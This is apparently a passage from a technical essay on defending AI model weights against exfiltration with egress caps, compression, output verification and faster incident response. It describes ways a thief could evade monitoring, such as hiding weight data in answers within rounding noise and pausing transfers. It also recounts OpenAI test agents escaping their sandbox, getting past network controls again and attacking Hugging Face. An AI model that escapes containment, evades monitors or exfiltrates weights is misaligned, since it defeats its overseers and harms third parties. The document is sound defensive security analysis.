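A company that serves customers has to let their answers out of the data center. If the cap is lower than this ordinary traffic, L, some customers get no answer. L is therefore the lowest cap the company can set without cutting its own service. A thief who used the whole of that cap would need:

**T = S / L**

If S is in terabytes and L is in terabytes a day, the ratio S/L is the longest transfer time, in days, that a cap can guarantee while the service keeps running. For the 2 TB file, a company that sends its customers 1 TB a day can guarantee at most 2 days. A cap of 100 GB a day would raise that to 20 days, but it would block most of the company's ordinary traffic. The 10 Mbit/s and 1 Mbit/s caps in the earlier table of transfer times would too.

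### Greenblatt's argument from 2024

Greenblatt expected the ratio to be favorable for a company's best model. He compared the file with everything the model would send out over its working life. If the total output is smaller than the file, the company can set a cap so tight that a theft would take longer than the model stays in service. His argument has four steps:

1. Companies won't use their best model vastly more than they trained it. Greenblatt expected it to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps far fewer. A company that expected more use than that would do better to spend more on training.
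2. Training data grows with the model. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the number of tokens it processes in use might be in the same ballpark as its parameter count.
3. Models read most tokens and write only a few. A customer may send a long document and get back a paragraph, and the document never has to leave the data center.
4. Text compresses far better than weights do. Greenblatt thought a 100-fold reduction plausible, which would bring each token down to about 0.1 bits.

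The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Suppose a model with 1 trillion parameters, stored in a 1 TB file, was trained on 20 trillion tokens and processes another 20 trillion in use, a tenth of them output. At two bytes per token, the output totals 4 TB, four times the size of the file. With 100 times as much use, it totals 400 TB. At 0.1 bits per token, these totals fall to 25 GB and 2.5 TB.

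Greenblatt also worked through a future model, GPT-6, which he supposed would take up 100 TB. He imagined that it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on earth, or 800 trillion tokens in all. The result depends on how far the text shrinks:

| Bits per token | Total output | Compared with a 100 TB file |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (no compression) | 1,600 TB | 16 times as large |
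| 1 | 100 TB | the same size |
| 0.1 | 10 TB | a tenth of the size |

The evidence for the last row was thin. Greenblatt's colleague Fabien Roger ran a small experiment with weak models that always chose the most likely next token and got below 1 bit per token. Reaching 0.1 bits looked unlikely without further measures, such as training the large model to write text that a small model can predict.

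The traffic figures in the post are now out of date. To check the book example, Greenblatt used a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day in early 2024. He assumed that GPT-4 produced a tenth of them, or about 2 trillion tokens in six months, and that output would grow tenfold with each generation. That gave 200 trillion tokens for GPT-6, a quarter of the figure in the book example.

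The 100 TB file size is also out of date. Estimates for current closed models are closer to 5 TB, and writing all those books would produce twice that much output, even at 0.1 bits per token. Spread over six months, though, that output is only 55 GB a day, and stealing the weights at that rate would still take three months.

### From token counts to bytes per site

Rinberg (2026) revisited the argument with newer numbers in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. Rinberg assumed that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 TB, so a cap high enough to allow that traffic would, on its own, delay a thief by about one day.

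The traffic estimate starts from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenRouter handled about 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025, or 1 trillion a day. Rinberg assumed that each token takes two bytes and that about half the tokens were output, and guessed that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter.

Rinberg calculates that 1 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, take up roughly 500 GB, but they take up 2 TB. Correcting this raises the estimate for OpenAI to 4 TB a day, enough to exfiltrate the 1 TB model in six hours. However, half is probably too high a share for output, as Rinberg acknowledged. A commenter on the post considered 10 percent plausible based on OpenRouter's numbers, which lowers the corrected estimate to 0.8 TB a day. This is close to the original 1 TB only because the two errors nearly cancel. Even 10 percent may be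 high, since among about 20 of Rinberg's colleagues in AI safety, roughly 20 times as much data went into the models as came out.

The same commenter made a separate estimate from Google's traffic. Google processed about 1 quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. If a tenth were output, that is 200 TB a month, or about 7 TB a day. Split among ten data centers, a number the commenter picked for illustration, that is about 700 GB a day each. Google's token count had doubled in the two months before July, and eight more months at that pace would multiply it by 16. The commenter settled on output of 1 to 10 TB per data center per day and model sizes of 1 to 10 TB, and Rinberg largely agreed. With those ranges, a theft could take anywhere from 2.4 hours to 10 days.

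Google's later counts show slower growth than the sixteenfold increase in eight months that the commenter assumed. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) gives over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier. Traffic grew about threefold in the ten months after July 2025.

Google also publishes a narrower count, of tokens that pass through its APIs, the interfaces outside developers use. Google (2025) put it at 7 billion a minute in October 2025. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) gives more than 16 billion, and Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai unveils strong Q2 results* reports 22 billion in July 2026. The newest figure, nearly 32 billion, comes from an October 29 post by Google's chief executive, cited in O'Shei's *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration* (2026). O'Shei thinks much of this is Google's own Search and Workspace traffic,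 but Alphabet described the first-quarter count as direct use by customers.

The next table applies the commenter's assumptions to these counts: 10 percent output, two bytes per token and ten sites with equal traffic.

| Google's count | Tokens a day | Output a day | Output per site | 2 TB file at a cap equal to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIs, October 2025 | 10 trillion | 2.0 TB | 0.2 TB | 9.9 days |
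| APIs, October 2026 | 46 trillion | 9.2 TB | 0.9 TB | 2.2 days |
| All products, May 2026 | 107 trillion | 21 TB | 2.1 TB | 22 hours |

Dividing by ten is the weakest step in this estimate. Nobody outside Google knows how many sites hold its best model, and spreading the traffic across sites helps only if the thief is confined to one of them. If the thief controls all ten, their caps add up, and the time in the last row falls to about two hours.

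These totals cover all of a company's models, but a cap around the flagship only has to allow the flagship's output. The flagship's share is uncertain, but the smaller it is, the lower the defender can set the cap. Hindustan Times reports that Google's faster, cheaper Flash models drove most of the growth in July. If the flagship produces a tenth of the output, as Greenblatt assumed for GPT-4, each time in the table becomes ten times as long. A company can measure its true L at the boundary, which is far better than estimating it from published totals.

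Growth in traffic is more troubling for defenders than any single estimate, because traffic can grow faster than model files. Google's API traffic grew 4.6-fold in the year to October 2026. If files double in size every 13 months, as Mistral's do, they grow only 1.9-fold in a year. At these rates, a company's S / L would fall from 20 days to about 8 in a year, unless it found a way to send out less data.

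### Spare capacity and displaced traffic

A working cap has to be somewhat higher than average traffic, because demand varies. The difference is spare capacity, and a thief can fill it without delaying a single answer. To go faster, the thief has to displace real traffic. If C is the cap and d is the share of ordinary traffic that the thief displaces, the usable rate is:

**R = C − (1 − d) × L**

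With a cap of 1.5 TB a day and 1 TB of ordinary traffic, the spare capacity is 0.5 TB a day, so the 2 TB file takes 4 days to copy out. If the thief stops the service and uses the whole cap, it takes 1.3 days. The table shows the same calculation for a tighter and a looser cap.

| Ordinary traffic displaced | Cap of 1.1 TB a day | Cap of 1.5 TB a day | Cap of 3 TB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 4 days | 24 hours |
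| 10 percent | 10 days | 3.3 days | 23 hours |
| 50 percent | 3.3 days | 2 days | 19 hours |
| All | 1.8 days | 1.3 days | 16 hours |

Tightening the cap from 1.5 to 1.1 TB adds 16 days to the exfiltration time if the thief avoids disrupting the service, but only half a day if the thief doesn't care about being noticed. With a cap far above ordinary traffic, a thief who avoids disruption can copy the weights almost as fast as one who doesn't.

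A commenter on Rinberg's post objected to the one-day estimate because someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. The commenter thought the important factors were how far the cap exceeds normal traffic and how long an attacker can get away with an obvious attack.

Rinberg agreed, but argued that the worst case is still useful. The limit is a hard one, and every extra day gives more time for monitoring and response. Someone who thinks an attacker could corrupt only 10 percent of the traffic can simply multiply the time by ten. A cap is also easy to check, since it should take under 200 lines of code, or may just be the capacity of a wire. Rinberg guessed that the spare capacity companies need would leave the estimate within the same order of magnitude, and noted that some limits allow short bursts while holding down the daily total.

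Multiplying the worst-case time by ten is right only if the cap has no slack. Under the 1.5 TB cap, a thief who displaces 10 percent of the traffic also gets the spare 0.5 TB, so the transfer takes 3.3 days, only two and a half times as long as the worst case. Slack is worth measuring separately. The company knows both its cap and its ordinary traffic, and it can lower the cap as soon as it understands its busiest days.

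### Compressing text before it crosses the boundary

A company can reduce L by compressing its answers inside the boundary and restoring them outside, on a machine that has no access to the weights. Language models are very good at this kind of compression. Both machines run the same small model to predict each token, and the sender transmits only enough information to correct the prediction. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The receiving machine recovers the text exactly.

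*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, by Rinberg and four co-authors, measures how well this compression works on real conversations between people and chatbots. Its ratios compare the compressed text with a list of token numbers, at about two bytes per token. Such a list is already about half the size of plain English text, so a company that now sends plain text would get ratios about twice as high.

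- Gzip, a common general-purpose compressor, reached only 0.77.
- Mistral-7B, a small open model, reached 0.18.
- The same model with an adapter trained on the topic of the conversation reached 0.09. When software had to choose the adapter from the customer's question alone, the ratio was 0.10.

How well output compresses depends on its topic. With matching adapters, role-play compressed to 0.05 and general chat to 0.11. Without them, programming compressed least, to 0.28. A cap has to allow for days when the mix of topics compresses poorly, so a company shouldn't set it from the overall average.

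A ratio of 0.09 means about 1.4 bits per token, roughly 14 times the 0.1 bits that Greenblatt hoped for. To get lower, the researchers gave up exact recovery. In one method, Anthropic's large model at the time, Claude Opus, first rewrote its own answer as briefly as it could. On competition mathematics, this lowered the ratio from 0.073 for the original answer to between 0.034 and 0.039. The rewritten answers were about four times shorter, but the ratio only fell by about half because the rewriting had removed the most predictable phrases, which took almost no bits to send.

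The most extreme method sends ten bits per response. A small model, Claude Haiku, tries a problem and then asks ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. A copy of Haiku inside the boundary can generate the same questions, so only the ten answers have to go out.

| Method | Ratio | Output, if 1 TB a day before | 2 TB file at a cap equal to L |
|---|---|---|---|
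| None | 1 | 1 TB | 2 days |
| Small model | 0.18 | 180 GB | 11 days |
| Small model with matching adapter | 0.09 | 90 GB | 22 days |
| Brief rewrite, then compression | 0.034–0.039 | 34–39 GB | 51–59 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006–0.0037 | 0.6–3.7 GB | 1.5–9 years |

The method in the last row is far from practical use, and Rinberg wrote that it isn't ready for production. Among problems that Haiku got wrong and a stronger model got right, it rescued 23 to 72 percent on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. Much of that had little to do with Opus, since Haiku did nearly as well on most of the tests when it answered its own questions, and did better on one set of competition problems (11 percent rescued, compared with 7). Opus was also given the correct solution, which it wouldn't have in a real service. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and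 inconsistent gains.

Both inexact methods give the customer text that differs from what the large model wrote. The researchers tested them on mathematics, science and code, where a program can check the answer. A mistake introduced by either method would be much harder to spot in advice or an essay. Rinberg considers silent failures unacceptable in most sensitive settings.

Exact compression requires both copies of the small model to produce identical probabilities, but different hardware, or even a different grouping of requests, can change their last digits. One mismatch can garble everything after it. The researchers limited the damage by restarting the code at intervals, but they still describe the general problem as open.

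Message headers also count against the cap. Chat services usually show an answer while the model is writing it, which requires many small messages. Each one carries 40 bytes of standard headers, as much as 20 uncompressed tokens. Greenblatt suggested bundling ten tokens from each of 128 customers into one message. At 1.4 bits per token, such a bundle holds about 230 bytes of text, so the headers add about a sixth. At 0.1 bits per token, it would hold only 16 bytes, less than the headers, so he assumed a purpose-built protocol.

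Reducing output traffic helps only if the company also lowers the cap. Suppose it compresses 1 TB of daily output to 90 GB but leaves the cap at 1.5 TB. The spare capacity grows from 0.5 to 1.41 TB a day, so a thief who stays under the cap can take the 2 TB file in 1.4 days instead of 4.

### Reasoning steps, images and video

A company can also keep a model's reasoning steps inside the boundary. If nine out of every ten tokens the model writes are reasoning, this cuts L to a tenth without compression. A count of generated tokens can therefore greatly overstate L. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, are a harder case because their commands have to cross the boundary if the tools run outside.

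Images, audio and video take much more capacity than text, so a service that produces them needs a higher cap. The sizes here are typical values chosen for illustration. A 1 MB image takes as much capacity as 500,000 uncompressed tokens, so a service that produces a million of them a day adds 1 TB to L. A minute of speech at 64 kbit/s is 480 kB, about 1,200 times as much as the same words sent as tokens. A minute of video at 5 Mbit/s is 37.5 MB, so fewer than 27,000 such clips add another terabyte. These formats are already compressed, so compressing them further would save little.

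The company can easily avoid raising the cap for speech by having the protected model send text, which a less sensitive program outside the boundary reads aloud. It can do the same for pictures if a separate image model draws them from a written description. If the protected model produces the images itself, the company has to accept a higher cap or withhold the feature from that model.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* extends this division of labor to text. In its layered design, the most capable model sends out only yes-or-no answers, and a weaker model outside writes the full response. Rinberg notes that the design loses much of its value if theft of the weaker model would also be too dangerous.

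### Public services and internal use

A model that only the company's own staff use sends out far less. Rinberg's group of about 20 colleagues, some of them using coding agents, received about 0.7 GB a day from models. At that rate, 1,000 researchers would receive 35 GB a day. With a cap at that level, the 2 TB file would take 57 days to send, before any compression. RAND's limit for its isolated network, 50 GB a month, leaves room for about 830 million uncompressed tokens a day, or 830,000 for each of the 1,000 researchers, which is more than anyone could read. Google's APIs would need about 5,500 times that limit under the assumptions used above.

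Internal use can also produce heavy traffic. If a company ran 100,000 agents around the clock, each writing 100 tokens a second, they would produce 1.7 TB a day. If nine-tenths of that were reasoning that stayed inside, 170 GB would still have to leave, and the ratio for the 2 TB file would be about 12 days. A small adapter remains exposed even when L is low. For a 100 MB adapter and 1 GB of output a day, Rinberg's estimate is 2.4 hours.

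The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft that a nonprofit task force published in March 2026, mainly addresses internal use. Its central example is an AI company that is close to automating its own research and whose best model is worth more used internally than sold to customers. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", small isolated networks inside a larger secured network that has no outside connections. The cap doesn't have to allow for public traffic, so L is only the traffic that crosses from an enclave into the rest of the company's secured network.

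The draft's hardware-enforced caps on each enclave work only if the models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, so the task force lists several ways to keep those outputs small. Operators can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, so their traffic stays inside. They can also remove reasoning tokens, combine results before sending them, or have the protected model send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, for less capable models outside to carry out.

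The draft's strictest limits apply to copying weights between data centers, which companies often do. Enclaves may not connect to each other over a network, and any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. The task force concedes that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. It hasn't settled how low the caps should be, but says they should depend on model size and the attackers a company expects.

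## How much time is left for detection and response

How low a cap has to be depends on how long the company takes to notice a theft and stop it. Five events matter:

1. The first byte of the weights crosses the boundary.
2. A monitoring system or a person raises an alert.
3. Staff confirm that the cause is a theft and not a fault or an unusually busy day.
4. Someone with the authority to cut the connection decides to do so.
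5. Staff, or an automatic system, cut it.

Detection time runs from the first event to the second, and response time from the second to the fifth. Together they make up the total delay, D. The defender prevents the thief from getting the whole file only if the transfer takes longer than that:

**T > D, where D = detection time + response time**

By the time the link is cut, the thief has:

**data lost = R × D**

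This can't exceed S, the size of the file. Suppose a company raises an alert after three days, spends a day confirming it, takes six hours to decide and needs another six to cut the link. For the 2 TB file, the losses add up as follows:

| Event | Time since first byte | Lost at 100 GB a day | Lost at 1 TB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 3 days | 300 GB | 2 TB |
| Confirmation | 4 days | 400 GB | 2 TB |
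| Decision | 4.25 days | 425 GB | 2 TB |
| Link cut | 4.5 days | 450 GB | 2 TB |

The thief gets 22.5 percent of the file under the tighter cap. Under the looser cap, the transfer ends a day before the alert, so responding faster to the alert would not prevent the theft.

Setting T equal to D gives the highest safe cap:

**highest safe cap = S / D**

For a 2 TB file and a total delay of 30 days, the cap is 67 GB a day, or about 6.2 Mbit/s. At that rate the last byte leaves just as the link goes down, so a real cap should be somewhat lower. A 10 TB file over the same delay allows 333 GB a day. If the thief would accept the 2-trillion-parameter example at 4.25 bits per parameter, the file is 1.06 TB and the cap drops to 35 GB a day.

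The formula assumes a steady rate limit. If the operator uses a token bucket, the burst counts toward the same allowance. With a 50 GB bucket, the steady rate for the 2 TB file can be at most (2,000 − 50) GB / 30 days, or 65 GB a day.

The safe cap is inversely proportional to the delay, so a company that reacts faster can serve more customers. For a 2 TB file, cutting the total delay from 30 days to 15 raises the cap from 67 to 133 GB a day. Many companies will have to start with the cap and calculate the delay it allows, because their ordinary traffic limits how low the cap can go. With a cap of 1 TB a day, the company has to detect and stop the theft of the same file within two days.

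### Three speeds of theft

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Rinberg and four co-authors, divides thefts into three ranges by speed:

- **Fast:** the weights are gone before people can intervene. In the paper's example, an attacker controls 10,000 servers and each sends out one ten-thousandth of the file.
- **Intermediate:** the transfer takes days or weeks, so a response team has a chance to notice and stop it.
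- **Slow:** the transfer takes months or years, and the model may no longer be valuable when the thief has all of it.

For the 2 TB file, each of the 10,000 servers would send only 200 MB. At 1 Gbit/s per server that takes 1.6 seconds, though the data center would need 10 Tbit/s of outside capacity. Even over a single 100 Gbit/s link, the transfer takes under three minutes. No team can confirm an alert and agree to disconnect paying customers in that time. An automatic cutoff might be fast enough, but false alarms would sometimes interrupt the company's service.

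A cap on total outbound data prevents a theft in the fast range, no matter how many servers the attacker controls. With a cap of 100 GB a day, the 2 TB file takes 20 days to exfiltrate, which is in the intermediate range and leaves enough time for human judgment to be useful. To push the theft into the slow range, the defender needs either a much lower cap or a check that limits the thief to a small part of the permitted traffic.

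The slow range protects commercial value better than it protects the public. A two-year-old model may be worth little to a competitor, but if it could help someone make a weapon when it was new, it can still do so. Better defenses may reduce that danger over time, but a company can't assume it will decline as quickly as the model's commercial value.

### Checking outputs to slow a theft

The same paper proposes a way to move thefts from the intermediate range to the slow one. It covers the case where an attacker controls the servers that run the model and hides weight data in answers to customers. The defense has three steps:

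1. A separate server logs each question and answer, along with the seed, the number that determines the random choices the model makes while writing.
2. An isolated verification server picks a random sample of the answers and runs the same questions and answers through a trusted copy of the model with the same seed.
3. Software compares each token in the answer with what the trusted copy would have produced. The security team investigates large differences.

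With the same seed, an honest server should produce almost exactly the same text. The software has to allow for small rounding differences between machines, and an attacker who wants to avoid an alarm can use only that variation.

The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts with answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that an attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity without detection. A theft would therefore take at least 200 times as long. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

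The one-day figure depends on reading the paper's "1000Gb" of daily traffic as gigabytes, which fits the 1 TB of text a day used elsewhere in the paper. At the same traffic, the standard 2 TB file would take two days to exfiltrate without the checks and more than 400 days with them.

The 200 days apply only to a thief who avoids triggering the alarm. One who ignores it can take the 1 TB model in a day, so the company needs both good detection and a total delay of less than a day. The paper's method detects hidden data but doesn't stop it. The paper suggests several responses, such as holding back answers until they pass the check and generating new ones when they fail, or slowing down the users and chips that produce the most suspicious tokens. Either could work without waiting for a person to decide.

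Checking a small sample can be enough to find a theft early. At 1 TB a day and 2 KB per message, the company sends 500 million messages a day. If 1 percent of them carry stolen data, a random sample of 100,000 will include about 1,000 of them. Checking a message also takes less chip time than writing one, because the trusted copy can process a finished answer in one pass. The paper estimates that chips do this three to five times more efficiently than they generate text, and the gap grows for long texts.

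Confirming an alert may be harder. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 0.01, or 1 percent, while the introduction gives 0.01 percent. The software scores individual tokens, so if it checks 50 million tokens a day, honest traffic would trigger about 5,000 flags at the lower rate and 500,000 at the higher one. Staff can't review that many one by one, so they have to combine the scores by user, by machine or over time. The paper leaves that choice to the company because it depends on how the attacker spreads the data.

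The estimate also assumes that the verification server and the logs are secure, that the attacker can't predict which answers will be checked, and that there is no other route out. The method hasn't been shown to work on a frontier model, and an attacker might find prompts that leave more room for variation than the 500 in the test. The 200-fold slowdown is therefore a promising result for small models, and a company should measure the slowdown on its own models before it relaxes a cap.

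### How long intruders go unnoticed

Detection times for other kinds of attack suggest roughly how long a defender might take to notice weight theft. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers targeted attacks that the Google-owned incident-response company investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, the number of days between an intrusion and its discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

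Dwell time begins when the intruder gets in, which may be long before the transfer of the weights starts. If an intruder takes 100 days to reach the weights and the company discovers the intrusion on day 122, the transfer has run for only 22 days. The whole dwell time is therefore a pessimistic estimate of how long the transfer runs before detection, provided that the dwell-time figure fits the kind of attacker.

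The 14-day median probably underestimates how long someone stealing weights would go undetected. In 14 percent of cases, and 44 percent of those involving ransomware, the victims first learned of the attack from the attackers. Extortionists have to announce themselves to get paid, while a spy can stay hidden. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities and so start with insider access.

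Half of intrusions also take longer than the median to detect. If every transfer began on the day of the intrusion, a company that set its cap to make a transfer take 14 days would detect about half of similar thefts too late to stop them, even if it responded instantly. The statistics leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the real times are longer than the published ones.

On the other hand, few of the companies in Mandiant's cases would have had a strict cap on outbound data and staff watching the total. A steady transfer of 100 GB a day should be easier to notice than an intruder who reads a few emails. How much easier depends on how well the company can distinguish the transfer from ordinary traffic.

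Mandiant found an average dwell time of 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders lasting access to network equipment. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, warns that companies that delete their logs after the standard 90 days can't reconstruct how such an intrusion began. At less than about 22 GB a day, a 2 TB transfer takes more than 90 days, so these companies would delete the earliest records of the theft before it was complete.

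### Two delays from 2026

Two incidents at AI companies show how differently detection and response can go. Nobody stole model weights in either of them.

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gives software access to its models. They used the models for purposes outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's risk report, the access had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

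Nearly all of the delay was detection time. If "several weeks" meant three, a thief taking weights at 100 GB a day on the same timeline would have taken 2.1 TB before the tip and about 6 GB during the 90-minute response. Detection a week earlier would have prevented the theft of 700 GB, compared with less than 6 GB for cutting the response to nine minutes.

The contractors' activity differed from a bulk transfer, and an egress cap might have triggered an earlier alert in a real theft. But monitoring can fail for a long time without anyone noticing. The Next Web reports that, on the same contractor platforms, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters against biological misuse and the logging of flagged traffic for eleven months.

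In the other incident, OpenAI had several alerts but was slow to recognize what they meant. AI agents that the company was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

- **Around May 26:** an internal team noticed an agent with internet access that it wasn't supposed to have.
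- **June 27:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, but advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- **July 5:** after another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. They took it offline the same day, and tests resumed on July 7.
- **July 8:** agents began to get around the network controls again and reached the public internet.
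- **July 11 to 13:** the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **July 19:** a new alert led OpenAI to investigate.
- **July 20:** OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack, informed Hugging Face and blocked outbound access from the test environment.

Nine days passed between the start of the break-in and the discovery of the link, or twelve counting from July 8. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, gives roughly ten days. Fortune (2026) gives eleven, using Hugging Face's dates, which put the start of the attack on July 9. The accounts differ mainly in what they count as the beginning.

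The last alert led to a block within about a day, but 23 days had passed since the June 27 alert. Staff had investigated that earlier alert and correctly identified its source, and the delay came from the decision that followed. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A company that caps outbound data can reduce the risk of a similar delay by deciding in advance which alerts require staff to cut the link and who may overrule them.

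The table applies these times to a theft of the 2 TB file. The last column gives the cap at which the transfer would take the whole interval.

| Interval | Length | Lost at 100 GB a day | Highest safe cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, discovery to containment | 90 minutes | 6 GB | 32 TB a day |
| OpenAI, July 19 alert to block | about 1 day | 100 GB | 2 TB a day |
| OpenAI, internet access to block | 12 days | 1.2 TB | 167 GB a day |
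| Median dwell time, all cases | 14 days | 1.4 TB | 143 GB a day |
| OpenAI, June 27 alert to block | 23 days | whole file | 87 GB a day |
| Median dwell time, espionage | 122 days | whole file | 16 GB a day |
| Average dwell time, BRICKSTORM | 393 days | whole file | 5 GB a day |

These intervals cover different stages of an incident. The Anthropic row and the two OpenAI rows that begin with an alert leave out the time before the alert, while the dwell times include the intruder's preparation but not the response. Still, a cap of 100 GB a day looks adequate for a company that reliably finds and stops a transfer within two weeks. It is far too high for a company that takes the typical 122 days to detect espionage, unless the intruder spends most of that time getting to the weights.

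### Why pauses don't reset the clock

A thief keeps every byte that has already arrived. If the transfer stops for a month, it can continue from the same point. T therefore measures time spent sending, and the calendar time between the first byte and the last may be much longer. The quantity that the defender needs to track is the total over all periods of transfer:

**total lost = R₁t₁ + R₂t₂ + … + Rₙtₙ**

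Each R is the transfer rate during one period, and each t is the length of that period. The thief has a complete copy when the sum of R × t over all periods reaches S.

This affects how a company should judge a successful response. Suppose it stops a theft after five days at 100 GB a day, reopens the link, and later has the same experience three more times. Each time, the total delay was only a quarter of the 20 days the thief needed. Together, the four incidents let out 2 TB. If the company expects up to n incidents during the life of the model, and can't tell whether the same thief is behind them, the cap should be:

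**highest safe cap = S / (n × D)**

OpenAI's experience in July shows why n may be greater than one. Staff took the compromised server offline on July 5, but by July 8 the agents had found another way out. Closing the link gives staff time to find the cause, but if the cause remains, the transfer can resume when the link reopens.

An alarm that measures only one day's traffic can miss a slow transfer. If it goes off at 50 GB of unexplained data in a day, a transfer of 10 GB a day never triggers it, and the 2 TB file is complete after 200 days. A second counter that never resets would reach 500 GB on day 50, when three-quarters of the file had yet to leave. A daily total for each exit takes only a few bytes, so even where full logs are too large to keep, there is no reason to delete the totals after 90 days.

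If a model is used only inside the company, the counter can include all outgoing data. But a public service that sends out 1 TB a day would bring that counter to 2 TB every two days even if no weights were stolen, so the company has to count only the data it can't account for, or an upper limit on that amount.

The output checks described above could supply such a limit. If at most 0.5 percent of 1 TB a day can carry stolen data undetected, the count rises by at most 5 GB a day. At that maximum rate, it would reach 1.06 TB, the size of a 4-bit copy, after about 213 days and 2 TB after 400 days. The company could then plan to lower the cap or withdraw the model from that service before the count gets too high.

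A model update doesn't necessarily justify resetting the counter to zero. If the company trains a new model from scratch, the stolen part of the old one doesn't help complete the new file. If it only fine-tunes the old weights, most of what the thief already has probably remains useful, and the change may be small enough to send as an adapter. The old model's counter should keep running as long as a copy of that model is on a server with an outside connection.

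### What a partial copy is worth

All the formulas so far count the defender as successful unless the attacker gets the whole file. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* makes the same assumption in its mathematical definition, where the attacker wins only by reconstructing every bit of the weights. Its proofs don't cover an attacker who would be satisfied with a partial or approximate copy.

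A partial copy of a dense model may be close to useless. Every token has to pass through every layer, so a copy without the last third of the layers can't finish the calculation. A mixture-of-experts model can still produce text with many of its experts missing, though less well, and a thief with enough computing power might repair some of the damage through further training.

A defender can allow for this by choosing a fraction f, the share of the file that the company is willing to lose. The safe cap becomes:

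**highest safe cap = f × S / D**

With the 2 TB file and a total delay of 30 days, the limits are:

| Largest acceptable loss | Data | Highest safe cap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 2 TB | 67 GB a day |
| Half | 1 TB | 33 GB a day |
| A quarter | 500 GB | 17 GB a day |
| A tenth | 200 GB | 6.7 GB a day |
| 1 percent | 20 GB | 0.67 GB a day |

The third row corresponds to RAND's warning that a quarter of some models might already be dangerous. The last row would suit a company that doesn't want to rely on RAND's doubt that 1 percent has any use, but few services could operate under such a strict limit.

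The company can combine f with k, the divisor for smaller copies, as long as each accounts for a different reduction. If the thief can halve the file by storing it in fewer bits, and a quarter of what remains is enough, the limit is 8.3 GB a day. If k already accounts for missing experts, lowering f for them too would count them twice.

Investigators also can't tell from the number of bytes lost how complete the thief's copy is. Twelve days at 100 GB a day, as in the OpenAI timeline, adds up to 1.2 TB. That is 60 percent of the 2 TB file but more than the whole 4-bit version, which is 1.06 TB. Unless investigators can establish which version the thief was copying, the company should assume it has lost all of the smaller one.

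## The chance that a transfer finishes undetected

A company can't know in advance how long it will take to notice a theft. The same monitoring might catch one transfer on its second day and another on its fiftieth, so a thief always has some chance of finishing first. The simplest model gives the defender the same chance, p, of noticing the theft on each day. The thief gets through one day with probability 1 − p, and through all T days with probability:

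**chance of success = (1 − p)^T**

The columns below match the 2 TB file under caps of 1 TB, 100 GB and 10 GB a day.

| Daily chance of detection | 2 days | 20 days | 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |
| 1% | 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 5% | 90% | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 81% | 12% | under 0.01% |

In continuous time, the same model uses a hazard rate, λ, which is the chance of detection per unit of time. The thief succeeds with probability exp(−λT). *Defense in Depth* (2019), which models an attacker working through a series of barriers, sets λ to one divided by the average time to discovery. Only the product of λ and T matters, so halving the average detection time helps the defender as much as halving the cap. If the median dwell times from the previous section applied to transfers, a 20-day transfer would succeed 37 percent of the time at the overall median of 14 days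 and 89 percent of the time at the espionage median of 122 days.

The formula rests on five assumptions:

- The chance is the same every day. Staff are as likely to notice the theft on day 1, when little data has left, as on day 19.
- Each day brings a fresh chance, whatever happened before. This fails if nobody noticed the theft because an alarm was broken, since the alarm is probably still broken the next day.
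- Noticing the theft stops it at once. If the response takes r days, an alert in the last r days comes too late, and the exponent becomes T − r. With p at 5 percent and a two-day response, a 20-day transfer succeeds 40 percent of the time instead of 36.
- Only a complete copy is worth anything to the thief.
- The speed of the transfer doesn't affect the daily chance of detection.

### Brown and colleagues' estimate

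Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, applied this formula to a model roughly like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. In their scenario, the thief can send data out only as a small part of the service's answers to its users.

They assumed that the service has 100 million daily users, each of whom receives ten pages of text (30 kB) a day. The thief controls 200,000 of those accounts and can use a tenth of what they receive. That gives a rate of 600 MB a day:

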